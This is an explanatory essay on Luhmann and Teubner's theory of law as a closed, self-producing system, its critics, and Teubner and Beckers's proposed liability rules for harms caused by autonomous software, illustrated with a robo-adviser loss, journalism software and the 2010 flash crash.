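# Luhmann and Teubner's autopoietic law and the limits of steering AI by law

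## What does it mean to call law a closed system that produces itself?

Autopoietic law is a theory in the sociology of law. It holds that a modern legal system makes its rules and decisions out of earlier rules and decisions, and that events elsewhere in society enter legal argument only in legal terms. Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist trained as a lawyer, developed it from the early 1980s as part of a general theory of society. Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law and legal sociology, applied it to debates about regulation. He concluded that law cannot directly control other parts of society, and that attempts to do so tend to fail in one of three ways, which he called the regulatory trilemma.

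If Teubner was right, his conclusion matters for current efforts to control AI companies and their algorithms through statutes and courts. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what "closed" and "produces itself" mean here, and both phrases are easy to misread.

### From cells to communications

"Autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making", is a system's production of its own elements out of its own elements. Critical Legal Thinking's *Niklas Luhmann* (2022) recounts that two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, coined the word in 1972 for the capacity of living cells to reproduce and organise themselves. A cell is a network of chemical processes that produces the molecules it is made of, including those of the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars but is not made of them. The cell still needs sugar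 and oxygen from outside, but it never takes in a finished piece of its own organisation.

Luhmann moved this idea from biology to society, and his claim that society consists of communications rather than people puts off many readers. A communication in his sense combines information, an utterance of it, and an understanding of the utterance, where misunderstanding counts as understanding too. No single participant controls the result, because the speaker cannot settle what the listener will make of the words, and the listener's reply, itself a communication, sets the terms for what comes next. Human beings remain necessary, as Baxter (1998) points out in *Autopoiesis and the 'Relative Autonomy' of Law*, but their bodies and minds are separate systems in society's environment.

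Luhmann divided society into function systems, which are society-wide networks of communication, such as law, the economy, science and politics, each with its own basic distinction. He gave up an older model of inputs and outputs passing between these spheres and asked how each one keeps itself going. In the 1960s the political scientist David Easton had described politics as a system that takes in demands and produces decisions, and the sociologist Talcott Parsons, with whom Luhmann had studied, had listed many exchanges between politics, the economy and other spheres. Baxter explains that if each sphere works by its own standards, an output from one has no reason to arrive in a form that another can use. A political demand, for example, matters in the economy only so far as it affects costs and prices, and economic criteria determine whether it does.

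### The circle of rules and decisions

In an invented case, someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine is safe, follows the answer, and suffers liver damage. A lawyer brings a negligence suit against the company that built the chatbot, and the court finds for the user.

That judgment is law, and not just one person's opinion, because the rules of negligence and court procedure authorise it. Those rules are law because earlier courts applied them, or because a legislature enacted them under a constitution that courts and officials treat as binding. Asking why those sources are law leads to more legal communications. Justice and state power may explain why people obey a rule or why anyone wanted it, but they don't make it legally valid. Decisions are valid because of rules that are themselves valid because decisions apply them.

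This is logically circular, but it works well enough as a process in time, because each decision relies on the existing rules and slightly changes them. The next lawyer with a chatbot case will cite the judgment, and the next court will continue the process whether it follows, distinguishes or overrules it.

Legislatures are part of this circle too. Suppose parliament responds to the case with a statute on medical advice from AI systems. The drafters have to guess how judges will read the text and fit it into existing case law, while the judges try to work out what the drafters meant. Baxter reports that this is why Luhmann rejected the view of courts as the bottom of a chain of command. He put courts at the "centre" of the legal system, because they must decide the cases that come to them, and legislation and contract-making at the "periphery". He expressly denied that this made courts more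 important than legislatures.

### What a court can take in

A code is a system's basic distinction. Law's code is legal/illegal, where "illegal" translates the German *Unrecht* and covers breaches of contract as well as crimes. Any communication that invokes this distinction belongs to the legal system. A landowner who tells a trespasser to leave is therefore taking part in law, even if no judge is involved.

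The code alone does not determine whether a given act is legal, so law also needs programmes, which are the rules for applying the code. These are constitutions, statutes, regulations, precedents and contracts. A closed system can adapt because its programmes can change while its code stays fixed. Luhmann held that every legal programme has the form "if A, then B", where A is some fact and B is a verdict of legal or illegal. He read even the family-law standard of "the best interests of the child" this way, with a present estimate of the future as the condition. But he distrusted rules that depend on forecasts, because he thought courts forecast badly and their wrong forecasts damage the authority of their decisions. A statute that made liability depend on the long-run safety of an AI model would presumably have worried him for the same reason.

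Operational closure means that only a system's own operations can continue it. In law, only legal communications produce further legal communications. This still allows for outside influence. Public anger or a bribe may well sway the judge in the chatbot case, but neither is a judgment, and a judge who gives way still has to write a decision that cites law. Andriychuk (2015), in *Exclusive legal positivism and legal autopoiesis*, notes that the theory's founders were accused of reviving a kind of legal solipsism and answered that closure concerns operations and goes together with openness.

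Luhmann's name for that other side is cognitive openness, a closed system's capacity to register facts about its surroundings in its own terms. In the chatbot case those terms are the categories of negligence:

- **Duty.** Did the company owe this user any care at all? The user's months of trusting conversation with the chatbot count only if they bear on that.
- **Fault.** Did the company fall short of what a reasonable company would have done? The engineers' belief that their model was as good as any on the market is evidence on the point and does not decide it.
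- **Causation.** Would the user have taken the same dose anyway? A study showing that such answers raise the rate of overdoses helps, but the court has to reach a finding about one person.
- **Damage.** What is the injury worth in money? Liver damage has a price in court. A lost faith in machines probably has none.

Whatever fits none of these headings has no place in the claim, however much it matters to the user or to an engineer.

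Expert evidence shows how the two sides work together. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), which Baxter discusses, the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it applies to the facts at issue. Science can therefore enter the courtroom, but only by passing a legal test. The Court remarked that scientists can revise their conclusions indefinitely, while a court must resolve a dispute finally and quickly. If a researcher testifies that the causes of the model's answer are still under study, the reply is scientifically respectable but may lose the case for whichever side carries the burden of proof.

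### Irritation and structural coupling

Suppose the user wins damages. The judgment enters the economy as a cost, not as a command, and economic reasoning determines how the company responds. It may retrain the model, buy insurance, raise its prices, add a disclaimer or leave the market for health advice. Luhmann called this kind of disturbance an irritation. It comes from outside the system, but the system's own structure determines its effect.

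A structural coupling is a lasting link through which two closed systems regularly disturb, or "irritate," each other. Luhmann's main examples were property and contract, which link law with the economy, and constitutions, which link law with politics. A contract is an enforceable obligation to a lawyer and an exchange to a trader, and neither meaning replaces the other. American sales law is a good test of law's closure, because the Uniform Commercial Code tells courts to interpret contracts in light of business practice. Baxter answers that the Code also ranks the sources a court may use, with the contract's express terms above the parties' past conduct and that conduct above the customs of the trade. A legal rule therefore determines how much weight courts give to the content that commerce supplies.

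Baxter would add negligence to the list. In law it means failing to act as a reasonably prudent person would, while in economics it means failing to take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. Courts sometimes borrow the economic definition, and firms plan around the legal one. This coupling matters most for the chatbot company because its lawyers and accountants can each assess the same untested safety filter in their own terms.

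### Companies are not function systems

Function systems have no address and cannot speak as a unit, as Luhmann said of the legal system and of society as a whole. Nobody can sue the economy, for example, but organisations can be sued and can speak as a unit. In *How the Law Thinks*, Teubner (1989) describes organisations as made up of decisions rather than members, and argues that an organisation becomes a collective actor when its own communications build up an identity to which it can attribute actions.

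An AI company is an organisation in this sense, and it takes part in several function systems. It sells subscriptions and raises capital, publishes research, signs contracts and answers lawsuits. A decision to delay a model's release can be at once a lost sale, a chance for more experiments and a step to limit liability.

The distinction between the economy and a company matters for any claim about steering, because even if law cannot dictate to the economy, a court may still be able to dictate to a company. An injunction names the company, and its managers can make obedience a premise of all their later decisions. Organisations are also closed systems, so the order changes nothing until the company decides to act on it, and in that decision it competes with revenue targets and research plans. But that obstacle lies inside one identifiable firm, which a regulator can inspect.

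### Does autonomy come in degrees?

Luhmann and Teubner disagree more than *A Purified Sociology of Law*, a critical essay on Luhmann, suggests when it calls Teubner his mouthpiece in legal doctrine. For Luhmann, a system is either autopoietic or not. Law is a separate system only if legal communications generate further legal communications through the legal/illegal code. He rejected the phrase "relative autonomy" because he thought it failed to distinguish anything from anything else.

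In *Law as an autopoietic system* (1993, first published in German in 1989), Teubner treats legal autonomy as a matter of degree. He divides law into legal acts, norms, procedures and doctrine. In a community that settles quarrels by general custom, none of these components is distinctively legal. Law gains some autonomy when lawyers define the components by legal means, for instance with a rule about what counts as a valid rule. It becomes autopoietic only when the components link up and produce one another, so that acts create norms, norms govern procedures and procedures yield new acts. Teubner calls this linkage a hypercycle, a term from the chemist Manfred Eigen's work on the origin of life.

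Teubner's version is more useful for research. If closure is all or nothing, every modern legal system has it equally, and it cannot explain why one country's courts resist pressure from a large industry better than another's. If closure is a matter of degree, researchers can at least ask whether it explains the difference. Teubner also allows more exchange between law and other spheres. Baxter describes Teubner's idea of "productive misreading", in which lawyers change a concept as they borrow it from elsewhere. For example, a judge who borrowed the engineers' word "hallucination" would have to turn it into something like a product defect or a careless statement before it could support a ruling.

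### Explanation or redefinition?

Critics have complained from early on that the theory makes law closed by definition. It defines the legal system as all communications that invoke the legal code, and those communications set the system's boundary, so nothing outside the boundary can operate within it. The American legal scholar Richard Lempert called the theory, as an account of legal autonomy, "true trivially or by definition". Baxter agrees that closure is a tautology and thinks Luhmann should have dropped the word "autonomy". Lempert wanted that word to mean law's independence from other sources of power, which can vary from place to place. Judges who hope for jobs at the AI company they are judging have lost some autonomy in Lempert's sense, but none in Luhmann's so long as their judgments keep to legal form.

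The reply is that closure has to be read together with structural coupling. In Baxter's account, "relative autonomy" means only that law is neither wholly dependent on the rest of society nor wholly independent of it. Closure and structural coupling together describe how law can be both dependent and independent. The court in the chatbot case depends on toxicologists for its facts and on the state to collect the damages, but on neither for what makes its decision a legal one. This adds to relative autonomy because it helps a researcher find the points where scientific or economic claims turn into legal ones, and gives a reason to expect losses there.

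The idea that each system has a single binary code is harder to defend. Luhmann never settled whether the economy's code was payment/non-payment, owning/not owning, or both, which is a problem if a system's unity depends on having a single code. A court can also award a specific sum, such as $11,413 in Baxter's example, which is hardly one side of a two-way choice. Baxter would discard the binary code and say only that legal communication revolves around the theme of legal validity. That change would leave the claim that law is a closed system largely intact.

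His more serious complaint is that systems connect at far more points than Luhmann's short list suggests. A lawyer's argument in court is both a legal operation and a service for a fee, and nobody would make it without the fee. If no lawyer expects the chatbot case to pay, the injury never becomes a legal claim, so an economic calculation determines what the court hears. Luhmann's definition of closure allows this much economic influence on law. By the same reasoning, it allows a judgment to change a company's conduct a great deal, so closure alone doesn't show that law is weak.

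## Why did Teubner think law cannot steer other parts of society directly?

Teubner needed further steps to conclude that direct regulation fails, because law's closure alone does not make it weak. He set out these steps while defending his 1983 proposal that law should stop prescribing results and instead shape how other fields regulate themselves. The legal sociologist Blankenburg (1984), in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, attacked the proposal as old procedural law under a new name. Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, replied by rebuilding it on the theory of closed systems. He admitted that the theory could not yet "claim with authority to be a fruitful paradigm" and adopted it as a heuristic, to see what would follow.

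### From closure to indirect steering

Teubner's argument starts from two premises, that law is closed and that the fields it regulates are closed too. In an economy, for example, payments lead to further payments, and in a school, lessons lead to further lessons. Teubner took the second premise largely from Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of specialised spheres.

If law and the field it regulates are both closed, neither can operate inside the other. Legislators and judges therefore work with a legal picture of the field, which Teubner calls an internal model. Facts enter the model when lawmakers define the conditions under which a rule applies, and again when courts turn social events into legal cases. A statute on school discipline, for example, deals with "pupils" and "offences" as its drafters defined them. Such a model can never be true in the sense of matching reality,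 but it is adequate if acting on it works.

The next premise is that the usual model of regulation is too simple. In this model, legislators in a welfare state choose a goal and write a rule, expecting the rule to change behaviour and the changed behaviour to bring about the goal. Suppose they cap rents to keep housing affordable. Landlords then earn a lower return, and some may sell their flats or put off repairs. The model doesn't predict this because it leaves out how landlords make decisions. Teubner concluded that regulation amounts to an "external stimulation of internal self-regulating processes", which nobody can in principle control from outside.

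The premises do not fully support that conclusion. Living cells are the original example of closed systems, yet drugs have quite reliable effects on them. A drug works through the cell's own chemistry, so the cell's structure determines the effect, but pharmacologists can learn what the effect will be. Closure likewise implies that a field's own workings determine its response to a rule, but not that lawmakers cannot predict the response. Whether they can predict it depends on how complicated the field is, how fast it changes and how good their model is, and may differ between rents and schools.

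### The regulatory trilemma

In the working paper *After legal instrumentalism?* (1984), Teubner sorted the failures of regulation into three kinds by what they damage.

The mildest failure is mutual indifference. The rule does not fit how the field operates, so in Teubner's words it "creates no change" in behaviour, and both law and the field carry on intact. Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 is a possible case. It set up legal procedures for labour disputes, and Blankenburg recounts that the trade unions boycotted them until the government had to give up the Act. But the unions understood the Act and organised against it, which looks more like refusal than a failure of two systems to connect.

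Teubner called the second failure the "over-legalization" of society, in which a rule takes hold so strongly that the field can no longer reproduce itself. According to Blankenburg, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought welfare law had done this to care for the poor by turning charity into enforceable claims and making the care impersonal. People who prefer a right to a favour might not consider that damage. Planned economies are a clearer case, though political command did more of the harm there than law. The political scientist Scharpf (1991), who generally defended the view that steering was possible, judged that state socialism had blocked the performance of spheres such as the economy and science by subjecting them directly to political logic.

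In the third case, the "over-socialization" of law, the regulated field survives, but it or politics "captures" law, and legal reasoning becomes "politicized", "economized" or "pedagogized". Max Weber had seen early signs of this in contract law, where legislatures and courts had begun to control the content of agreements. In *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), Teubner quotes Weber's warning that judgments lose precision if economic or ethical arguments replace legal concepts. For instance, a judge deciding whether an interest rate is fair may simply adopt an economist's estimate of the lender's risk, which leaves later judges little precedent to follow.

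The trilemma lists three ways regulation can fail, but it does not show that every direct rule must fail. According to *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms* (Ubilla, 2024), Teubner counted regulation as successful when it leaves the self-reproduction of both law and the regulated field intact. Rules that go beyond those limits fail in one of the three ways. But without an independent measure of when a field's self-reproduction is in danger, an observer can identify the limit only after a rule has crossed it, and can then explain any failure as a breach of it.

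### Reflexive law and collective bargaining

Teubner developed his alternative, reflexive law, through a historical comparison. The formal law of the nineteenth century set general rules for private dealings and left the results to the parties. It suited closed fields rather well, but markets left to themselves did serious harm to the society around them. The welfare state responded with substantive law, which prescribes results. Reflexive law is still meant to intervene, but without taking responsibility for particular results. It consists of rules about organisation, procedure and the distribution of rights and powers.

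The three kinds of law treat contracts differently. Under formal law, a court checks only whether the parties validly agreed. Under substantive law, legislators or judges rewrite terms they find unacceptable. Reflexive law tries to equalise the parties' bargaining power beforehand and make them consider the effects on outsiders, then lets them agree to whatever terms they like.

Teubner's main example was collective bargaining. A parliament that set wages for every trade would have to know what each employer could pay and how many jobs each rate would eliminate. It can instead protect the right to form unions, determine who may negotiate for whom, and regulate strikes and lockouts. Unions and employers then settle wages using knowledge that legislators lack. The law still affects the outcome, since a union that can lawfully strike will usually win higher wages than one that can't. Deregulation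 would leave the existing distribution of power in place, whereas these laws change it.

To change bargaining sensibly, though, lawmakers need to know who has power and how a given strike rule would affect that power. Reflexive law therefore requires them to know less about wages, but a good deal about bargaining.

### Black boxes, interference and organisations

Teubner looked to cybernetics, the study of control and communication, for a way to get such knowledge. He treated law and the field it regulates as black boxes to each other. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings are hidden. Each side observes how its own actions and the other's responses go together over time, without trying to explain what happens inside the other. Legislators might lengthen the notice that unions must give before a strike and see whether strikes become rarer,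 while unions learn how courts treat short notice. After enough rounds, both can rely on certain patterns without knowing their causes. The box is then "whitened", meaning that the interaction has become transparent even though the interior is still hidden.

This is sensible advice, but it weakens the claim that nobody can control a closed field from outside. If legislators learn that a rule regularly brings a certain response, they can choose the rule to get that response. The pattern may break down once unions or employers learn to exploit it. How long it lasts is a practical question that can't be settled from the theory of closure.

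In his 1993 book on law as an autopoietic system, Teubner added an account of how closed systems make contact. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Ubilla, that law regulates society by combining "information" and "interference". Law constructs information for itself by observing other fields. Interference goes beyond observation, because a single communicative event belongs to two systems at once. For example, signing a wage agreement is one event in both law and the economy, so a change in the legal conditions for a valid agreement affects the economic transaction as it takes place.

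Organisations provide another link, since a ministry can negotiate with an employers' federation. Even with these links, Teubner wrote, law could regulate only in an "extremely indirect and rather uncertain way", and no amount of reflexivity would remove the double barrier created by the closure of both law and the fields it tries to regulate.

### Is reflexive law just procedural law?

Blankenburg thought Teubner had discovered something lawmakers had always done. When prudent legislators enter a new field, they regulate procedure and leave the substance for later. The Prussian General Law of the eighteenth century left many matters to guilds and landowners, and Blankenburg found it met Teubner's criteria exactly.

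He also argued that procedural rules usually increase regulation, because they give people new grounds for going to court and because bodies given discretion write detailed rules of their own. His evidence from German labour courts is mixed. Most of their cases came from dismissed employees, who typically won money rather than their jobs back, so the courts largely failed to achieve the legislation's aim of preventing unjust dismissals. Yet the threat of a lawsuit helped to enforce labour law in larger firms and led companies to write more internal rules.

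Blankenburg said that Teubner's account of collective bargaining turned reality on its head. According to Blankenburg, workers used strikes, slow-downs and boycotts, often in breach of the law, to force employers to negotiate, and legislation came afterwards to tame the conflict. This history seems right, but it weakens Teubner's theory less than Blankenburg supposed. The theory would lead one to expect something close to this, in which a field develops its own way of settling wages and legislators later modify it.

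Teubner replied that procedure is as old as law, and that the interesting question was which procedures suit highly autonomous fields. He also denied having promised less law; he expected legalization to continue and hoped its quality would change. This answers the suggestion that he was a naive deregulator. The charge that reflexive law was nothing new is harder to answer, because its novelty now depends on specifying the right procedures, and his reply offers mainly the black-box technique for doing that.

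### Regulators and firms in the North Sea

Offshore oil gives some idea of how the different kinds of law fare in practice. Paterson (1997), in a doctoral thesis that Teubner supervised, describes three successive approaches to health and safety at work in the North Sea: a formal system without substantive state intervention, then detailed prescription, then a system of goals and audits. These very nearly match Teubner's sequence of formal, substantive and reflexive law. Critics eventually accused the law of being part of the problem at every stage, including the last.

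From 1989 to 1991, Born and Goldschmidt studied how legal regulation related to decisions about acceptable risk on offshore installations. They focused on three kinds of contact between authorities and private actors: developing subsidiary rules, discussing projects and carrying out audits. In *Legal Regulation and Communicative Couplings* (1997), they found that when regulation connects the closed systems of law and the economy, the link may itself develop into a new independent system, which they called the discursive system.

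Born and Goldschmidt expected consequences for democracy as well as for regulation. If inspectors and company engineers work out between themselves what counts as an acceptable risk, they may understand each other well while parliament and the workers on the platform can no longer follow what is being decided. That would be a serious drawback of indirect regulation, which relies on this kind of contact. But the study covers one industry, and Born and Goldschmidt left open how far the finding generalises. They also interpreted their material through systems theory from the start, so the result is more an illustration of closure than a test of it.

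### Luhmann's doubts

Luhmann criticized reflexive law, even though it rests on his own theory. In *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* ("Some Problems with 'Reflexive Law'"), Luhmann (1985) agreed that the closure of other fields limits legal regulation. But law is closed as well, and he saw no adequate theory of how a system that can regulate only itself could regulate others.

One of his examples was the legal concept of action, which courts use to decide who is liable for what. A court can adopt a new definition, but as Ubilla reports the argument, nothing guarantees that people outside the courtroom will understand or organise their actions accordingly. Luhmann also used the example of evasive behaviour. He concluded that reflexive law "can only be self-reflexive law". It may make lawyers more aware of how little their categories match the world they regulate, and he thought this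 would already be a great deal.

Another worry was that reflexive law could undermine law's function, which for Luhmann is to keep expectations stable when events disappoint them. A creditor, for example, is still entitled to expect payment after the debtor defaults. If judges revised the rules whenever they learned something new about a regulated field, legal expectations would lose this stability. Reflexive law would then lead to the over-socialization that Teubner designed it to avoid.

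Ubilla answers that new rules enter a large body of existing ones, which can keep expectations stable while lawmakers experiment. Ubilla also drops the demanding condition, set in Teubner's 1993 book, that a reflexive legal system recognise itself as one closed system among others. Legislators can learn from earlier regulatory failures, and lawyers with some training in sociology can apply the lessons in new legislation, without anyone adopting Luhmann's vocabulary. Ubilla's example is the conservation right, a new kind of property right for environmental protection that Chile recently enacted. On this account, reflexive law is possible in principle, but Ubilla accepts that only case-by-case evidence can show whether a particular legal form has the hoped-for effect.

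### Do governments steer by bargaining with organisations?

Scharpf objected that Luhmann had misidentified the state's opponents. They debated political steering at a congress of German political scientists in 1988, and Scharpf returned to the dispute after Luhmann's death in a lecture, *Politische Steuerung* (Scharpf, 2004). Luhmann had compared attempts to steer the economy to a Hopi rain dance. But Scharpf and his colleague Renate Mayntz had studied many government programmes, some of which had worked. During the stagflation crisis of the 1970s and early 1980s, some countries kept full employment with fairly stable prices while others suffered mass unemployment and rising inflation. All of these countries had a closed economy in Luhmann's sense, so closure cannot explain why their results differed.

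Scharpf looked for the explanation in institutions and organised actors. A government that wants lower medical costs deals with doctors' associations, insurers and hospitals rather than with "the health system", and these organisations can understand a proposal, make a counter-offer and keep or break an agreement. Mayntz found that resistance to steering in German health care came more from the political opposition of such groups than from the closure of medicine. The British unions' boycott of the Industrial Relations Act fits her explanation better than it fits mutual indifference. An organisation strong enough to block a law may also be able to deliver its members' cooperation, which gives a government reason to bargain with it.

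Scharpf also doubted that only meaningless disturbances pass from one sphere to another. Research had shown that financial incentives influenced companies' decisions considerably more when combined with persuasion. A consumer boycott could push an oil company towards a particular decision about its Brent Spar installation only because environmental campaigners made clear what the boycott was for.

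Luhmann replied that anyone who sets a purpose in the world must then pursue it against the world, and it will not turn out as planned. Scharpf accepted this as a warning. He compared steering to a sailing regatta, in which crews with unreliable compasses try to hold a rough course through changing weather. Some boats fail, but a crewed yacht is still different from a drifting raft. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much control the word "steering" implies. Mölders (2021), in *Irritation Design*, defines steering modestly as getting others, with all their peculiarities, to solve social problems instead of causing them. On that definition, Mölders concludes that the concept is still viable, with conditions.

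Scharpf, too, conceded that a focus on actors tends to underrate the outlook specific to each sphere. For example, a hospital manager and a finance minister may reach an agreement and still pursue different things under it. He also thought that national governments had found the economy much harder to steer since the late 1960s, especially after they abolished capital controls. But he attributed this mainly to political decisions, not to the economy being unsteerable in principle.

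His objection is stronger against Luhmann than against Teubner, who had already included organisations among the links between law and other fields. But it does challenge Teubner's use of the word "indirect". If a ministry makes a deal with an industry federation and the member firms comply, the influence has passed through the firms' own decisions, as Teubner's theory requires. The ministry has still got what it wanted, and most defenders of direct regulation claimed no more than that.

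## What does Teubner propose for algorithms and digital companies?

Teubner wants to give some software a limited legal status, so that the people and companies behind it have to pay for its wrong decisions. A court needs someone to hold liable, just as a government that steers by bargaining, as Scharpf described, needs organisations to bargain with. Autonomous software can leave the court without a defendant, because it may cause harm even though its maker, owner and user all took proper care.

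### How can software be an actor without a mind?

*Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007) begins with companies, which have no consciousness but still sign contracts and commit wrongs. As in Teubner's earlier account of organisations, they can do this because communications attribute actions to them. Human beings become persons in society in much the same way. Nobody else has access to their thoughts, so others deal with a "person" constructed from what they say and do.

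On Teubner's view, people can treat a program as an actor without first finding out whether it is conscious. If a traveller asks a booking program for a fare, reads the reply as an offer and accepts it, the exchange has all the parts of a communication: information, an utterance and an understanding. Luhmann, however, reserved action for humans and social systems, and thought that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning. Teubner went further by drawing on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who uses the word "actant" for a non-human thing that resists people's expectations and changes how they act.

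Teubner thinks people personify things to cope with uncertainty. Someone playing chess against the computer Deep Blue can't work out what its circuits will do, but can treat it as an opponent, try a move and watch the reply. Each side's choice then depends on the other's, which sociologists call double contingency. The player is still uncertain, but has a way to choose the next move.

Societies have differed widely in what they treat as persons. In 1522 a church court in Autun, France, tried the local rats for eating the barley crop, and the rats won by default because the court could not settle when they had to appear. A single society may also treat something as an actor in one sphere but not in another. In the early twentieth century, for example, labour unions were powerful in politics but lacked the legal personality that corporations had. Teubner expects software to become an actor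 in some markets and perhaps in court, but probably not in politics, let alone in morality or religion. He intends legal status for electronic agents to protect society, which he thinks will need it, unlike animal rights, which protect animals from people.

Contract law had already moved some way in this direction. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model statute, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it, and the contract binds the people who use the programs.

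Liability requires a more exact test of when software acts autonomously. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital Legal Subjects?"), Teubner (2019) uses decision under uncertainty as the test. The program must choose between alternatives by optimising several criteria, and its programmer can correct the choice but cannot predict it or explain it afterwards. Teubner rejects intelligence, empathy, self-awareness and even the ability to learn as tests.

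The last condition makes legal autonomy depend on whether researchers can explain a model's errors. Once they can, the model is no longer autonomous in Teubner's sense, and the people it harms have to rely on negligence or product liability. That seems right if the explanation reveals that a programmer was careless. But suppose tests show that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in a million answers, and that releasing it is still reasonable because doctors make the mistake more often. The company could foresee such errors without being at fault, and it is unclear whether Teubner's rule would help the victim.

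### Why three liability rules?

Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood?*, distinguished three risks, which arise when software decides alone, when it works closely with people, and when many programs interact. He then developed a liability rule for each with Anna Beckers, a private-law scholar at Maastricht, in the book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022). Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, give a shorter version:

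| | Digital assistance | Human-machine hybrid | Interconnected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine behaviour** | Individual: one algorithm carries out a task | Hybrid: people and algorithms work closely together | Collective: many algorithms react to one another |
| **Social institution** | A principal delegates to an agent | An association makes collective decisions | Society is exposed to "invisible machines" |
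| **Risk** | The user cannot control the agent's decisions | Nobody can trace a decision to one member | Nobody can identify a responsible actor |
| **Liability rule** | Principal-agent liability: the user or operator pays | Enterprise liability: the network pays, usually the producer first | Fund liability: the industry pays through a fund |
| **Algorithm's legal status** | Limited legal personhood | Member of a network | Part of a risk pool |

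By 2023, Teubner had become more cautious about legal personhood. In 2018 he wanted limited personhood for the software agent, the hybrid and the risk pool. He and Beckers later kept it only for digital assistance, and treated a hybrid with its own rights and duties as a future possibility.

Beckers and Teubner reject a single liability rule for all AI. Lawyers who want one usually treat software in one of three ways: as a tool whose operator is strictly liable (liable without fault), as something like an employee whose employer is liable for it, or as an "e-person" that pays from its own assets. Strict liability would make the operator liable for risks that programmers, manufacturers or a whole industry had created. An e-person makes sense only if software pursues its own interests, and in a large network a victim could never find the e-person responsible. Beckers and Teubner keep the employee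 model, but only for software that carries out a task for an identifiable user.

In their view, separate rules for lawnmowers, surgical robots and kitchen appliances would be no better. Legislators would probably regulate whichever machine was politically "hot", and industries with good lobbyists would face weaker rules. A pedestrian hit by an automated car might then receive compensation while a patient harmed by hospital software got nothing.

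They took the three kinds of machine behaviour from computer research, but they deny that technology alone should determine liability. Between technology and law they place "socio-digital institutions", which are settled expectations about how algorithms will behave in a particular setting. In Luhmann's terms, these institutions are structural couplings. For example, the same language model is a tool for a clerk who checks every line it writes, but an agent for a firm that lets it negotiate with suppliers, because the suppliers expect the firm to honour the deals it makes. Such expectations often have the same "if A, then B" form as legal rules, so judges can turn them into law without first settling what the technology really is.

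This middle layer is useful for digital assistance, where it separates tools from agents. It adds less to the other two types, because each kind of machine behaviour corresponds to one institution and one rule. The classification can also be hard to apply. In a favourable 2023 review of the book, García-Micó gives Google's autocomplete as an example of interconnected systems, while Beckers and Teubner mention it in connection with digital assistance. If autocomplete defamed someone, an industry fund would pay under the first reading and presumably Google under the second.

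### The robo-adviser, the journalists and the flash crash

Samathur Li, a Hong Kong businessman, sued an investment broker for $23 million over losses caused by a computer system called K1. K1 was supposed to gauge investors' mood from online sources and predict US stock futures. It did well in early simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. On 14 February 2018 it lost over $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level.

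A court would first ask whether the broker had personally broken any duty. If not, Beckers and Teubner think Li would get nothing under current law. Under their proposed rule, the broker would still have to pay if K1 made an autonomous decision that no programmer could foresee or explain, and that decision breached a duty owed to Li and caused the loss. The damages would cover purely financial loss, which strict liability usually excludes.

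Teubner's best argument for holding firms liable when software they use to perform a contract causes a breach is equal treatment. Under the German Civil Code, a firm that uses a human helper to perform a contract is liable for the helper's breaches. It should not escape liability by giving the same task to software.

But a losing trade is not in itself a breach, since careful human brokers lose money too. Beckers and Teubner call the stop-loss order unlawful without explaining which duty it broke. A court would need a standard of care for trading software, perhaps based on what a competent broker or a comparable program would have done, and the outcome of most cases would depend on it.

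The rule also makes only the user liable. If a bank uses a model built by an AI company, the bank pays, and the AI company faces only product liability. Beckers and Teubner defend this by arguing that the bank chose to delegate. Other lawyers think this is unfair to users and would also treat manufacturers, or firms that supply updates, as principals.

The second case is partly fictitious. An international group of journalists used software to sort the Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. Beckers and Teubner invent a false accusation against an innocent person, and assume that the software worked as programmed and the journalists checked its output properly. Under their proposal, a court would attribute the accusation to the journalists and software together. The victim could sue either the news organisation in control or the producer of the software, and whoever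 paid could recover part of the money from the others, according to how much each controlled the network and profited from it. This resembles market-share liability, which García-Micó says American courts developed in the 1980s for victims of the drug diethylstilbestrol.

The example shows a smaller gap in liability than it seems to. In England, for instance, a newspaper that publishes a false and damaging accusation is generally liable unless it has a defence, whether the reporter or the software made the mistake. Enterprise liability would matter more where a claimant must prove individual fault, as when a doctor and a diagnostic program reach a wrong diagnosis together.

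The third case is the brief collapse of US share prices on 6 May 2010. The US Department of Justice pursued one trader, Navinder Sarao, for "spoofing", or placing orders he did not intend to carry out to mislead other traders' programs. Beckers and Teubner accept that this triggered the crash, but attribute most of the damage to similarly programmed algorithms that reinforced one another faster than any human could intervene. They would compensate victims from a fund under the financial regulator, modelled on the US Superfund for environmental damage. A small fee on the firms that make and use trading algorithms would finance it. The regulator could also order a "digital clean-up", for example by making firms slow their algorithms down.

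Losses would qualify for compensation only if the networked algorithms had broken a law or trading rule, so ordinary market swings would not count. This condition is awkward because the scheme gives up looking for a responsible actor. In 2010, Sarao himself committed the clearest breach. The sociologist Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, agrees with most of Teubner's theory but raises a related doubt. Calling something an "action" normally means attributing it to an actor, and a network of algorithms may not have one. Bora suggests that lawyers should admit they are constructing a point where the search for causes stops.

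A fund also has to match the reach of the network. García-Micó notes that a worldwide fund would require international cooperation that is hard to achieve. The book's fallback is a European fund, in the hope that other countries would adopt the EU's standard.

### Does software need legal status at all?

The legal theorist Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, thinks Teubner's proposal is unnecessary and unsuitable. Even if software communicates, that is not enough reason to give it legal capacity, because plant and animal communities would then qualify too. Auer would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats first. Product liability already applies to manufacturers whatever their legal form, so courts can assign responsibility without creating new legal persons.

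Auer also argues that rules about agents and helpers work through incentives. The risk of having to pay discourages a human agent from exceeding his authority. It doesn't deter a program, and the program's makers could simply program it to stay within its authority. Finally, Auer denies that every uncompensated loss is a scandal, since most accidents involve no breach of duty and the victim normally bears the loss.

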